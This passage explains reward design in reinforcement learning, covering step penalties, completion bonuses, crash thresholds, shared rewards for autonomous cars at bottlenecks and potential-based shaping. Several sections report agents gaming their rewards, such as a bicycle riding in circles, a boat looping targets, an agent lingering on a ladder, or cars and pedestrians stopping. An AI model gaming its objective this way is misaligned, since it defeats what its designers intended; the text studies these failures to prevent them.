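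Part of the answer is that the test holds traffic speed fixed, but a car that blocks a single lane slows the traffic. Zhang and colleagues give a maximum of 14 vehicles per 100 metres of lane, so a full queue in the 600 metres before the merge has 84. A ramp vehicle arrives every 18 seconds and takes about 14 seconds to drive its 300 metres to the exit, so on average fewer than one vehicle is moving at any time. The average speed of all the vehicles is then about 0.2 metres per second, and a bonus above about 3 is enough to make the blocking car leave.

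However, the car would not leave promptly. Waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as the reward for that step exceeds (1 − γ)B, which is 0.04 here. A car that maximised this reward would hold up the queue until the average speed had dropped to about 1.2 metres per second before driving off.

The trained cars evidently didn't do this, since traffic under the bonus-only policy averaged 13.1 metres per second. Training probably never found the behaviour that earns more reward. Cui and colleagues suggest, in discussing the cars' inputs, that the cars meet mostly heavy congestion early in training. Staying earns little reward then, so the bonus is large by comparison, and by the time traffic flows freely the policy has already learned to drive through.

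The training algorithm may also have helped. It estimates an action's value partly from the rewards that follow and partly from a learned prediction of later rewards. A parameter, set to 0.95 in this experiment, reduces the weight of each further step's reward on top of the discount factor, and the prediction is used to make up the difference. While the predictions are still poor, the algorithm behaves roughly as if the discount factor were 0.998 × 0.95, or about 0.948. The bonus needed in free-flowing traffic is then 13.5 instead of 350, so a bonus of 20 is large enough.

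Neither explanation has been tested directly. If either is right, the bonus worked because of how the cars learned, and longer training or a better algorithm might bring the stopping back. The results show a faint sign of trouble. Of the six settings with a bonus, the bonus-only policy had the lowest average speed and the widest confidence interval, at plus or minus 1.1 metres per second, while none of the others exceeded 0.23.

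Zhang and colleagues reused the combined reward, with a penalty weight of 0.9, a bonus of 20 and the same discount factor, but raised the time limit to 14,000 steps, almost two hours. They trained 30 policies under different traffic conditions and picked the most robust. It outperformed all-human traffic on the original road with as few as 1 per cent AVs. It also improved traffic on roads with a second ramp or a second lane, although it was trained on neither. They did not compare different rewards, so their results support the combination but do not show how much each part contributes.

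### A shared reward for outflow

Cui and colleagues avoided rewarding individual cars for outflow because the reward would reach each car too late. In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (2020), Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues did use this reward and had to deal with the problems it caused.

The road is a simplified model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, on which four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Traffic flows without congestion when fewer than 2,300 vehicles arrive per hour. Above 2,500, it almost always jams, and the jam lasts until arrivals have been low for a long time. AVs can prevent the jam by waiting at the entrance to the bottleneck and letting traffic through in batches, as a traffic light would. A stopped car on this road may therefore be doing what the designer wants, provided it starts again at the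 right moment.

At each step, every AV on the road receives the same reward, the number of vehicles that have just left the road divided by 50. An AV stops receiving this reward when it leaves. If all AVs received it for the same length of time, they would have the same return and no conflict of interest. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two vehicles each decide once whether to enter the bottleneck ("Go") or wait ("No Go"). In the first version, vehicles share the reward whether or not they have left. The first number in each cell is Vehicle 1's reward and the second is Vehicle 2's.

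| Reward continues after the exit | Vehicle 2: Go | Vehicle 2: No Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1: Go** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Vehicle 1: No Go** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both vehicles go, they cause congestion and get 1 each. If one goes and the other waits, traffic flows and both get 2. If both wait, neither leaves and both get 0. The best outcomes, where one goes and one waits, are also *Nash equilibria*, meaning neither vehicle can gain by changing its choice alone. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either vehicle could raise its reward from 0 to 2 by going.

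In the second version, a vehicle that goes alone has left before the benefit arrives, so it gets nothing:

| Reward stops at the exit | Vehicle 2: Go | Vehicle 2: No Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1: Go** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Vehicle 1: No Go** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Waiting is now never worse for a vehicle than going. If the other vehicle goes, waiting gives a reward of 2 and going gives 1, and if the other waits, both choices give 0. Both vehicles waiting is therefore an equilibrium, though a weak one, since neither would lose anything by going instead. One vehicle going while the other waits is also still an equilibrium, but the vehicle that goes gets no reward. Vinitsky and colleagues expect learning to drift towards waiting, because the vehicles that waited will tend to have collected the most reward.

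The second table is not entirely consistent. Two vehicles that both go get 1 each, although a vehicle that goes alone gets nothing because it has left. Perhaps congestion keeps both in the system long enough to be rewarded for some outflow, but the paper doesn't explain why. Replacing the 1s with 0s wouldn't change the conclusion, because waiting would still never be worse than going.

The car at the front of Cui and colleagues' queue faced the same conflict. Cars in that queue were rewarded for the speed of other cars, while the cars here are rewarded when other cars leave. In both cases, the car whose exit would help everyone stops receiving reward once it leaves.

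### Sending cars back to the entrance

One way to fix this is to keep rewarding vehicles after they leave, as in the first table, but Vinitsky and colleagues decided against it because the reward would become very noisy. A car that left early would keep receiving rewards for traffic it had hardly influenced, and the algorithm would have to determine which rewards were related to the car's driving.

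They instead changed the road used in training. The simulation first runs for 300 seconds without control to fill the road with traffic. For the next 1,000 seconds, it returns every vehicle that reaches the exit to the entrance. An AV now stays in the simulation whether it goes or waits, so it can't collect more rewards by delaying its exit. The task is therefore continuing within each run, and the reward is again a shared measure that each AV collects for as long as the others do.

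The researchers also warn that cars that keep coming back could learn to manipulate the bottleneck from one lap to the next, which would be useless on a real bridge. They therefore switched rerouting off when they tested the trained policies. This keeps the behavior from inflating the test results, but it doesn't stop a policy from learning it during training.

Even with rerouting, the task is still hard to learn. An AV that enters the bottleneck waits 20 steps or more for any reward from its decision, and it shares that reward with up to 200 others. Once a jam has formed, a single car that holds back has almost no effect on it, so it is hard for the cars to learn to clear it together.

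With 3,500 vehicles an hour arriving, about 1,550 an hour got through the bottleneck when there were no AVs. Under the policy with the fullest information about surrounding traffic, outflow rose to 1,817 vehicles an hour when 5 per cent of vehicles were AVs, 1,888 at 10 per cent, 1,980 at 20 per cent and 2,034 at 40 per cent. These gains of 17 to 31 per cent are slightly below the 20 to 33 per cent in the paper's abstract. At 40 per cent AVs, outflow matched that of a controller using traffic lights. At 10 per cent, outflow was about 100 vehicles an hour lower when the AVs had no information about the bottleneck beyond what a car's own sensors could provide.

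These figures depend on favourable conditions. The simulation forbade lane changes, and allowing them sharply reduced the gains when there were few AVs, because human drivers moved into whichever lane was flowing. The researchers also ran the final training 35 times for each policy and kept the best run. With 10 per cent AVs, most runs ended with a good policy, but with 40 per cent, the rewards fluctuated rapidly during training.

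They also report that in these runs an average reward of around 10 per AV indicated a good policy, slightly above 8 meant that all the cars were rushing into the bottleneck, and below 2 meant that most of them had come to a full stop. With rerouting on, standing still brought far less reward than driving well, so a car that stopped for good would be a sign that training had failed.

How much rerouting contributed to the higher outflow is unknown. Vinitsky and colleagues compared sensors, shares of AVs and lane-changing rules, but used rerouting in every training run they reported. Vinitsky's dissertation still lists the method among the study's contributions, as a "simple trick" that makes the two equilibria align. The two-vehicle game gives good reason to expect that cars trained without it would wait too long. Measuring the effect would require training the same cars with and without rerouting,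 over many runs each, and testing both groups on the open road.

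## Setting a penalty for each step

Vinitsky and colleagues removed the gain from staying by changing the road on which their cars trained. It is usually simpler to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every step the agent remains in the task. On Cui and colleagues' highway, this step penalty alone was enough to keep traffic moving. If the agent also receives other rewards, the penalty has to exceed everything it can collect by staying. But the larger the penalty, the more the agent gains from any early ending, including a crash.

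### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an agent loses c at every step and receives a bonus B for finishing. If it is n steps from the exit and wastes one step, it pays one more penalty and receives the bonus one step later, so its return falls by

γⁿ × (c + (1 − γ)B)

Without discounting, a wasted step lowers the return by the step penalty c. When γ = 0.99 and the agent is right beside the exit, a bonus of 20 alone makes the loss 0.2, and adding a penalty of 1 raises it to 1.2. The factor γⁿ weakens both effects when the exit is far away.

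Most agents also receive positive rewards before they finish. Let m be the largest total these can reach in a single step. If the penalty c is greater than m, every extra step lowers the return, whatever the agent does. The highway reward met this condition whenever the penalty weight was above 0.5.

*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that fails this check. A car-like robot receives 500 for getting out of a dead end, loses 100 for a collision and loses 500 for a crash. At each step it also receives its speed, its turning rate and the part of its velocity that points towards the exit. The researchers made the terminal rewards large so that the crash penalty would far exceed anything the robot could gain from these small terms, but this holds only for a single step, because the small terms add up. If the robot drives forwards and then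 backwards, its direction rewards cancel out, but it keeps the rewards for speed and turning. If those average 0.5 each, it collects 500 in 500 steps without leaving. Whether that beats escaping depends on the time limit and the discount factor.

If the top speed and the top turning rate were both 1, the three small terms could add up to 3 in one step, so a penalty above 3 would make every step negative. A penalty just above 2 would still stop the robot from gaining by circling, because the reward for direction cancels over any path that returns to its starting point. The designer needs to check every possible loop before using the smaller penalty, as in the loop test that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, but can use the larger one without this check.

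In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), the step penalty is large enough that the agent can't gain by moving back and forth. A simulated robot arm has to move its tip past two pillars to a target. It receives 5 on arrival, and on each step it loses 0.05 plus its distance from the target in metres. It also receives a reward whenever it reduces that distance and loses nothing extra for moving away, so it could collect the progress reward repeatedly by moving back and forth. But a step covers at most 5 centimetres, which earns 0.05, and the arm can earn this only every second step. Over two steps, it loses 0.10 to the step penalty and more to the distance term.

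The best policy depends only on the ratios between the rewards. Multiplying every term by ten leaves the policy unchanged, but raising the step penalty alone makes the agent weigh delay more heavily against the other terms.

### Why a penalty can speed up learning

A step penalty can also help an agent find the exit. As the stay-or-finish calculation showed, a robot that receives a reward only at the exit may explore at random for a very long time. Suppose a corridor is 20 steps long, and the robot can either move one step forward or return to the start. If it chooses at random, it needs about two million steps on average to get through.

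Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the task removes this problem when moves have predictable results. The robot receives −1 for each action and nothing at the goal. Its estimates for all actions start at zero, as before. When it tries an action, the penalty lowers its estimate for that action. The untried actions still have an estimate of zero, so it prefers one of them the next time it is in the same place. The robot therefore explores systematically without being programmed to.

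According to Sowerby and colleagues, the improvement means that learning time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, rather than exponentially with the number of states. For the corridor, with 2 actions and 21 states including the exit, that product is 882. The true bound also includes a constant factor, but 882 is far below two million.

The speed-up depends on the initial estimates. Koenig and Simmons showed in a later paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), that changing these estimates also makes the problem tractable. With a penalty for each step, an initial estimate of zero is too high, so the robot favours actions it hasn't tried. A designer worried about the side effects of a penalty can therefore keep the goal reward and start the estimates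 high. The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate estimate for each state or action, and don't automatically apply to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

The formula for the return lost by wasting a step explains the action gaps that Sowerby and colleagues calculated for their chain of 60 states. With γ = 0.95 and 59 steps to go, the gap under the penalty is γⁿ = 0.0485, and the gap under the goal reward is a twentieth of that. A third reward, which they call "combo", gives both −1 per step and 1 at the goal, and has a gap of 0.0509.

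They also calculated how far the discount factor could fall before the gap dropped below 0.01. The limit was about 0.925 for the penalty and 0.924 for the combination, but with the goal reward the gap was already below 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.95. They therefore predicted that the penalty and the combination would perform about equally well and that both would beat the goal reward, and the training results matched these predictions. Adding the bonus to the penalty therefore did little to speed up learning on this chain.

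Giving some steps a smaller penalty than others can undo part of the benefit. When Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the chain and set the penalty there to 0.7 instead of 1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. When they used an optimisation program to set a reward for every state, all the intermediate rewards were negative, which prevents the agent from preferring those states to the goal.

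*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested whether returning an agent to its start at random moments helps it learn MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In a version with a longer valley and a penalty of 1 per step, how often the car was returned made little difference, though the highest rates slightly slowed learning. The researchers attribute this to the penalty, which gives the car information at every step, so that finding the goal no longer limits how fast it learns. They trained 2,048 agents for each rate, so the similarity in results is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the study compared reset rates and did not measure how much time the penalty itself saves.

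### When a crash stops the penalties

If a crash ends the episode, it also ends the penalties. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learned driving, describes this for Q-learning, where the learned value of a collision is just the reward for that step. If continuing would have brought a more negative total, the algorithm assigns the collision a higher value than continuing.

Suppose that an agent needs n more steps to finish, loses c at each and receives a bonus B at the end. Finishing returns B − cn. Crashing at once returns −P, where P is the crash penalty. Finishing is better only if

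P > cn − B

With 50 steps to go, a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 20 for finishing, an agent that finishes gets a return of −30, so any crash penalty below 30 is too small to deter it from crashing immediately. (If the step penalty also applies on the step when the agent crashes, the threshold falls to 29.) Discounting reduces both the later step penalties and the bonus, and at γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 27.

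The number of steps should be based on the farthest the agent can get from the exit, because the threshold rises with that distance. A penalty large enough for an agent 50 steps away is too small for one that has taken a wrong turn and is 80 steps away, where the threshold is 60. Cui and colleagues didn't face this problem because their simulator prevented crashes.

The condition also assumes that the agent can finish if it tries. Early in training it usually can't. Suppose a beginner crashes in nine out of ten attempts, after 25 steps on average, and otherwise finishes in 50. With the same step cost and bonus, an attempt returns 0.1 × (−30) + 0.9 × (−25 − P), or −25.5 − 0.9P. The beginner could also crash at once, or stand still until the time limit. With a limit of 200 steps and no discounting, its expected returns are:

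| Crash penalty | Crash at once | Try to finish | Stand still for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | −31 | −53.4 | −200 |
| 225 | −225 | −228 | −200 |
| 300 | −300 | −295.5 | −200 |

A crash penalty of 31 is enough for a competent agent, but at that level a beginner does best by crashing at once, because it would probably crash anyway and incur step penalties first. Above 200, the beginner does best by standing still. No value of the crash penalty makes attempting the task its best choice, since attempting it beats crashing only above 255 and beats standing still only below about 194. Raising the time limit to 500 steps increases the total penalty for standing still, so that any crash penalty between 255 and about 527 works. Training can also start from a more competent policy, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues suggest for the car that learns to stay parked.

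Something like this may have happened to Hao's robot arm. In preliminary runs, where touching a pillar ended the episode, arms trained without an extra penalty for coming close to the pillars collided every time. In the final version of the reward, the penalty for a collision is 0.2. If the preliminary version used the same figures, an arm hovering 0.3 metres from its target would lose 0.35 per step, more than it would lose by colliding. An arm that could reach the target in ten steps would still do better by going there, because the bonus of 5 would exceed its losses on the way. The reward would therefore be a problem early in training, before the arm had learned to reach the target.

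Hao doesn't give a cause, and another explanation is plausible. Every straight line from the start to a target passes through a pillar, so an arm that followed the distance reward would also collide. Testing larger collision penalties in the preliminary setting might have shown which explanation is right, but Hao tried them only after changing what happens in a collision.

### Crashes that do not end the episode

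Hao changed the task so that the arm passes through the pillars and loses 0.2 for each step inside one. The episode continues after a collision, so the arm can no longer avoid step penalties by colliding. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) does the same for simulated cars, which lose 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road, keep driving, and receive 1 at their destination. It has no step penalty, so a car that stands still gets zero. Ignoring discounting, a car that arrives after one collision gets 0.25, and one that arrives after two gets −0.5. A car early in training therefore gains by trying to reach its destination as long as it expects to arrive with no more than one collision.

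Keeping the episode going does not stop an agent from passing too close to obstacles, because a step penalty favours short routes and the shortest route around an obstacle runs along its surface. Hao trained arms with pillars they could not sense, each 3 centimetres in radius, and then tested the arms with larger pillars. Without a penalty for coming close to the pillars, the arms passed 9.6 millimetres from them. They reached the target without a collision in 92.5 per cent of runs at the original size but in only 9.5 per cent at a radius of 5.5 centimetres.

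Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 left the arm's distance from the pillar almost unchanged, at 9.9 millimetres, and raising it to 10 increased the distance to 17.3 millimetres. With the largest pillars, the success rates were only 8.8 and 18.0 per cent respectively. A collision penalty has no effect on an arm that passes just outside the pillar, so even a large one gives little reason to leave more room. Penalising the arm for coming within 8 centimetres of the pillar worked much better. The arm then stayed 47.9 millimetres away and succeeded in 89.4 per cent of runs with the largest pillars, though its path was about 19 per cent longer. These figures come from 30 training runs for each of the two main rewards and 10 for each larger penalty, so the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, but they cover only one simulated task.

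Some designers also penalise running out of time. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a robot that inspects objects receives a small penalty per step and the same large penalty for a timeout as for a collision. Without discounting, equal penalties are a mistake if the robot may be unable to finish, because it can avoid the remaining step penalties by crashing at once. To remove this incentive, the collision penalty has to exceed the timeout penalty by at least the penalty per step times the number of steps remaining.

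Discounting changes the answer because postponing a penalty makes it smaller. Each step of waiting adds the step penalty c but reduces the final penalty P by (1 − γ)P, so waiting is better than crashing if P > c/(1 − γ), however many steps remain. At γ = 0.99, P has to be more than 100 times c. Meeting this condition only makes the robot prefer waiting to crashing. During training, the inspection robot often rotated in place until time ran out. Its other rewards, including one for its orientation towards the target, may have contributed.

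### A grid where the best exit changes

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows both failures in one small example. A robot starts in a corner of a grid with four columns and three rows. The opposite corner is an exit worth +1, and the cell next to it is an exit worth −1. One cell in the middle is blocked. Each move has an 80 per cent chance of going in the intended direction and a 10 per cent chance of slipping to each side. If the robot hits a wall, it stays where it is.

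Gao (2021), in *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lists how the best policy changes with the reward for every other cell, without discounting:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Go to +1 without any risk of slipping into −1, even if this means walking into a wall many times |
| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer way round to +1, with a small risk in some cells |
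| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest way to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
| Below −1.6284 | Go to the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |

The robot's aim is sensible in the three middle rows, but the penalty also determines how much risk it takes. A designer who wanted a careful robot and set the penalty at 0.2 would get one that took a riskier route than necessary to the right exit. A penalty of 0.2 does not look large in this grid, since it is only a fifth of the reward at the good exit.

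The crash condition explains roughly where the last row begins. From the start, the good exit is five moves away and the bad one is four. Choosing the bad exit saves one step but lowers the exit reward by 2, so without slipping it would be the better choice only if the penalty per step were more than 2. Slipping makes routes longer on average and can put the robot in the bad exit even when it is heading for the good one, which lowers the threshold to about 1.63.

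The danger starts earlier in cells near the bad exit. In the corner beside it, the good exit is four moves away and the bad one is a single move, so the bad exit saves three steps and the threshold without slipping is only 2/3. Solving the grid's equations with slipping gives about 0.45. At a penalty of 0.5, then, a robot at the start still heads for the good exit, but one that has slipped into that corner walks into the bad exit on purpose. Tests that always begin at the start could easily miss this. (Gao has one other cell beside the bad exit heading for the good one at any penalty above 1.6284. The equations show that it too turns to the bad exit at about 1.65.)

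Some rewards that produce the intended policy are easier to learn from than others. The usual values for this grid are −0.04 per step, +1 and −1. Sowerby and colleagues used their optimisation program to find another set, −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1. Averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 steps each, Q-learning ranked the intended action highest 88,364 times with the new set and 83,666 times with the old one. The gain is modest, and finding the new values required knowing the intended policy and how the environment works.

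### What happens when the algorithm fixes the sign

Imitation learning lets us compare positive and negative rewards in a more controlled way, because the designer can change the reward's sign without changing the task. The two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert.

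The positive formula fails by a wide margin in the toy example that Kostrikov and colleagues used to show survival bias. At γ = 0.99, the direct path has the higher return only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the final move. With a perfectly trained classifier, it is about 63 per cent.

They also separated the effect of the reward's sign from what the classifier had learned. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with a classifier that always gave 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the expert's demonstrations had no effect. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a method that copies the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has learned anything from the expert.

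Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive formula on tasks that the agent should finish quickly, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach for a block or push one block against another. Given 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely with this formula. It quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations with the researchers' own method, which also learns a reward for the state after the episode ends.

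*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara) compares always-positive and always-negative rewards with a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. It uses five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode by failing. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends it, whether or not the agent has opened the red one first. In DistShift, stepping into lava also ends it.

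The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the agent completed the task. In the rows marked "constant", the classifier always gave 0.5. The row for a learned final reward is Kostrikov and colleagues' method, as adapted by Jena and colleagues to their own training algorithm.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
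| Positive, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned final reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The positive reward failed almost everywhere, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. This matches Jena and colleagues' calculation for an ideal classifier, which gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. Under that reward, looping just before the goal earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, and almost everyone trains with a higher value.

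A constant negative reward was enough to solve Empty without any information from the expert, because the agent could stop the penalties only by reaching the goal. In GoToDoor, it made the agent head for the nearest door. The paper's text gives a success rate of 25 per cent for this case, as expected with four doors, but its table gives 38 per cent.

The evidence for early-termination bias under the trained negative reward is weaker. In GoToDoor, agents trained with it had shorter episodes on average and succeeded less often than those trained with the neutral reward, as we would expect if the bias were present. But each figure comes from three training runs with 20 tests each, so the success rates of 93 and 97 per cent are about 56 and 58 successes out of 60. The gap in DistShift, 51 against 58, is larger, but three training runs are too few to settle the question. Agents trained with the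 negative reward also did fairly well in all three tasks, probably because the trained classifier penalised the wrong endings heavily enough in most cases.

The two groups also disagree about the mixed-sign formula. Kostrikov and colleagues found that, in an existing method, it could make episodes end early. At the start of training, the classifier easily tells the agent from the expert, so D is low and nearly every reward is negative. The agent may then learn to end the episode before it has learned to imitate anything. Jena and colleagues argue that the formula is unbiased, but they assume an ideal classifier that already rewards every expert action, so their argument does not cover this early phase. The results are compatible, since Kostrikov and colleagues were concerned with tasks where the agent should stay alive, while Jena and colleagues tested tasks it should finish. In tasks the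 agent should finish, an early push towards ending the episode may even help.

A designer who knows whether ending early usually means success or failure can choose the sign of the rewards accordingly. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for simulated aircraft from comparisons between pairs of flights. These comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, and the researchers forced all the rewards in a task to have the same sign. They used positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length, where the sign didn't affect the incentive to stop. They used negative rewards for landing, because a landing episode that ends early has usually succeeded. The episode ends when the aircraft passes the intended landing point or after 25 steps. Hitting the ground short of the runway doesn't end it, so the aircraft still receives the remaining penalties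 after such a crash.

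## Setting a bonus for completion

A step penalty gives an agent a reason to end its episode, but not to prefer one ending over another. A completion bonus gives the agent a reason to prefer the ending the designer intended, since it receives the bonus only for that ending.

Without discounting, a bonus of B for the intended ending gives the same ranking of policies as a penalty of B for every other outcome, including timeouts, because the two versions differ by B in every run. The bonus therefore covers failures the designer didn't think of, which a list of separate penalties would miss.

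### How much care a bonus buys

The ratio of bonus to step penalty determines how much risk the agent takes to save time. Pardo and colleagues designed a queue of cars for which this is easy to calculate. The agent's car starts nine places from its exit. At each step it can wait, with a 50 per cent chance of moving up a place, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of moving up and a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of c per step and sets the bonus to B, with no discounting or time limit.

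Let V be the return the car can expect once it has moved up a place. Waiting to move up takes two steps on average, so it is worth V − 2c. Trying to overtake until the car moves up or crashes is worth (0.8V − c)/0.9. Overtaking is better when V is less than 8c.

In the last place before the exit, V equals the bonus B, so the car waits its turn if B is at least 8c, where c is the penalty per step. At the back of the queue, the car has eight more places to wait for after this one, at 2c each. V is therefore B − 16c, and the car waits only if B is at least 24c. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a bonus of 2.4 makes the car wait at every place. A bonus of 1.5 makes it overtake from the back and wait only for the last four places. A car that always overtakes reaches the exit about 35 per cent of the time.

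### Where the bonus loses its force

Without a step penalty or discounting, a completion bonus gives the agent no reason to hurry, as in the maze robot example. With discounting, the bonus is worth less to the agent the farther it is from the goal, and any step penalties also add up to more over the longer route.

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, where simulated pedestrians had to reach a goal using as little energy as possible. Per kilogram of body mass, a typical pedestrian uses 2.23 joules a second standing still and 2.23 + 1.26v² walking at v metres per second. Walking uses the least energy per metre at about 1.33 metres per second, when it uses exactly twice as much energy per second as standing. If the reward is the negative of the energy used, it acts as a step penalty, which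 a pedestrian walking at that speed can halve by standing still.

If the goal is 100 steps away at that speed and each step lasts a tenth of a second, then at γ = 0.99 the agent uses about 28.3 in discounted energy by walking there and 22.3 by standing still for ever. The goal needs a bonus of about 16 to make the walk worthwhile. For a goal twice as far away, the bonus has to be about 120, because the walk uses more energy and the bonus, discounted to the start, is worth only 13 per cent of its full amount.

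The researchers included a one-time reward for arriving, but pedestrians trained on this reward, energy use and a collision penalty still learned to stand still in all five scenarios. Discounting is one possible cause. Another is the problem that can keep a beginner's car parked. While a pedestrian still usually fails to arrive, the only improvement it can easily find is to slow down. A bonus can't counter this until the agent has collected it a few times.

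### Rewards for getting part of the way

Rewarding progress before the agent arrives speeds up learning, but it can also leave the agent with no reason to finish, which is the fault the bonus was meant to correct.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that an agent rewarded for getting closer to the goal learned to ride in circles and collect the reward indefinitely.

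Any reward for approaching the goal has this flaw if there is no penalty for retreating. Suppose the bicycle receives 1 for each metre it gets closer, the goal is 1,000 metres away, and it rides in a circle 50 metres across that does not contain the goal. On every lap it gets 50 metres closer and then 50 metres further away, so it earns 50. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 once, which is less than the 1,050 it earns from 21 laps.

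Bonuses for fixed milestones can fail in the same way. In a boat-racing game that Marklund and colleagues describe, the agent received rewards for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never completed the lap. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to use a ladder to fetch a key. An algorithm had learned the reward from human feedback, and this reward was high as the agent climbed. Finishing the level would have ended the game, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead.

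Marklund and colleagues also show how small a milestone reward can be and still do this. Their example has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a milestone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward M. Each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent can then stay at the milestone or go on to the goal, from which it returns to the waiting state. The task never ends, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step.

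With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer changes the milestone's reward from −1 to +1, a twentieth of the goal's reward, because the milestone leads to the goal. Cycling then earns about 0.21 per step, but staying at the milestone earns 1. The agent therefore stays there and gets −1 per step under the original reward, the worst possible average.

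The paper names two features that make a task vulnerable. The agent can't often return to high-reward states, and it can easily return to low-reward states that lead towards them. The first feature is always present when completing the task ends the episode, because the agent can collect the completion bonus only once. The paper's theorem covers only the three-state example, and the games are illustrations. But the calculation needs no unusual assumptions, and it applies to any milestone where the agent can wait and collect the reward again.

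### Making the gains cancel

The circling bicycle would have gained nothing if it had lost as much by moving away as it earned by approaching. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

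F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The table compares three shaping rewards at γ = 0.99 in a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 5 and 8. The last two columns give discounted totals for an agent that starts at A.

| Shaping reward | A to B | B to C | C to A | One lap | Looping for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases in Φ only | 5 | 3 | 0 | 7.97 | 268 |
| Change in Φ, without γ | 5 | 3 | −8 | 0.13 | 4.4 |
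| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 4.95 | 2.92 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding only the increases reproduces the error in the bicycle example. Subtracting the decreases removes nearly all of the error, but the agent still earns a small net reward because the gains come before the losses, and discounting makes the later losses count for less. Including the discount factor γ in the formula removes this net reward.

The cancellation works on any path. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

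(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the agent never stops and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect that number, so the shaping can't change which policy is best.

If the episode ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on when and where the agent stopped, so every terminal state must have a potential of zero. Suppose a car can crash at C, and the designer computes the wreck's potential from its position, which gives 8. The path from A to B to C to a crash then earns a total shaping reward of about 7.8, whereas looping earns nothing. If the wreck's potential is set to zero instead, the crash step gives −8, and the total is zero again.

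The same rule applies to the intended exit. A car leaving from C gives back 8 on its last step, which is correct even though it can look like a mistake in the reward. Potential-based shaping therefore provides no reason to finish, so that reason still has to come from the completion bonus or the step penalty. A designer who leaves a positive potential at the exit has in effect raised the bonus, which is safe only if the other endings don't also keep a positive potential.

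Ng and colleagues also prove that a shaping reward of any other form may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task. A potential can be based on the distance to the goal or on subgoals, so the designer can usually keep the guidance that the progress reward was meant to provide.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that starts with value estimates based on Φ makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts without them but receives the shaping rewards. Shaping of this kind is therefore a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it. It has the same effect as changing the initial estimates, which Koenig and Simmons found to matter so much for exploration.

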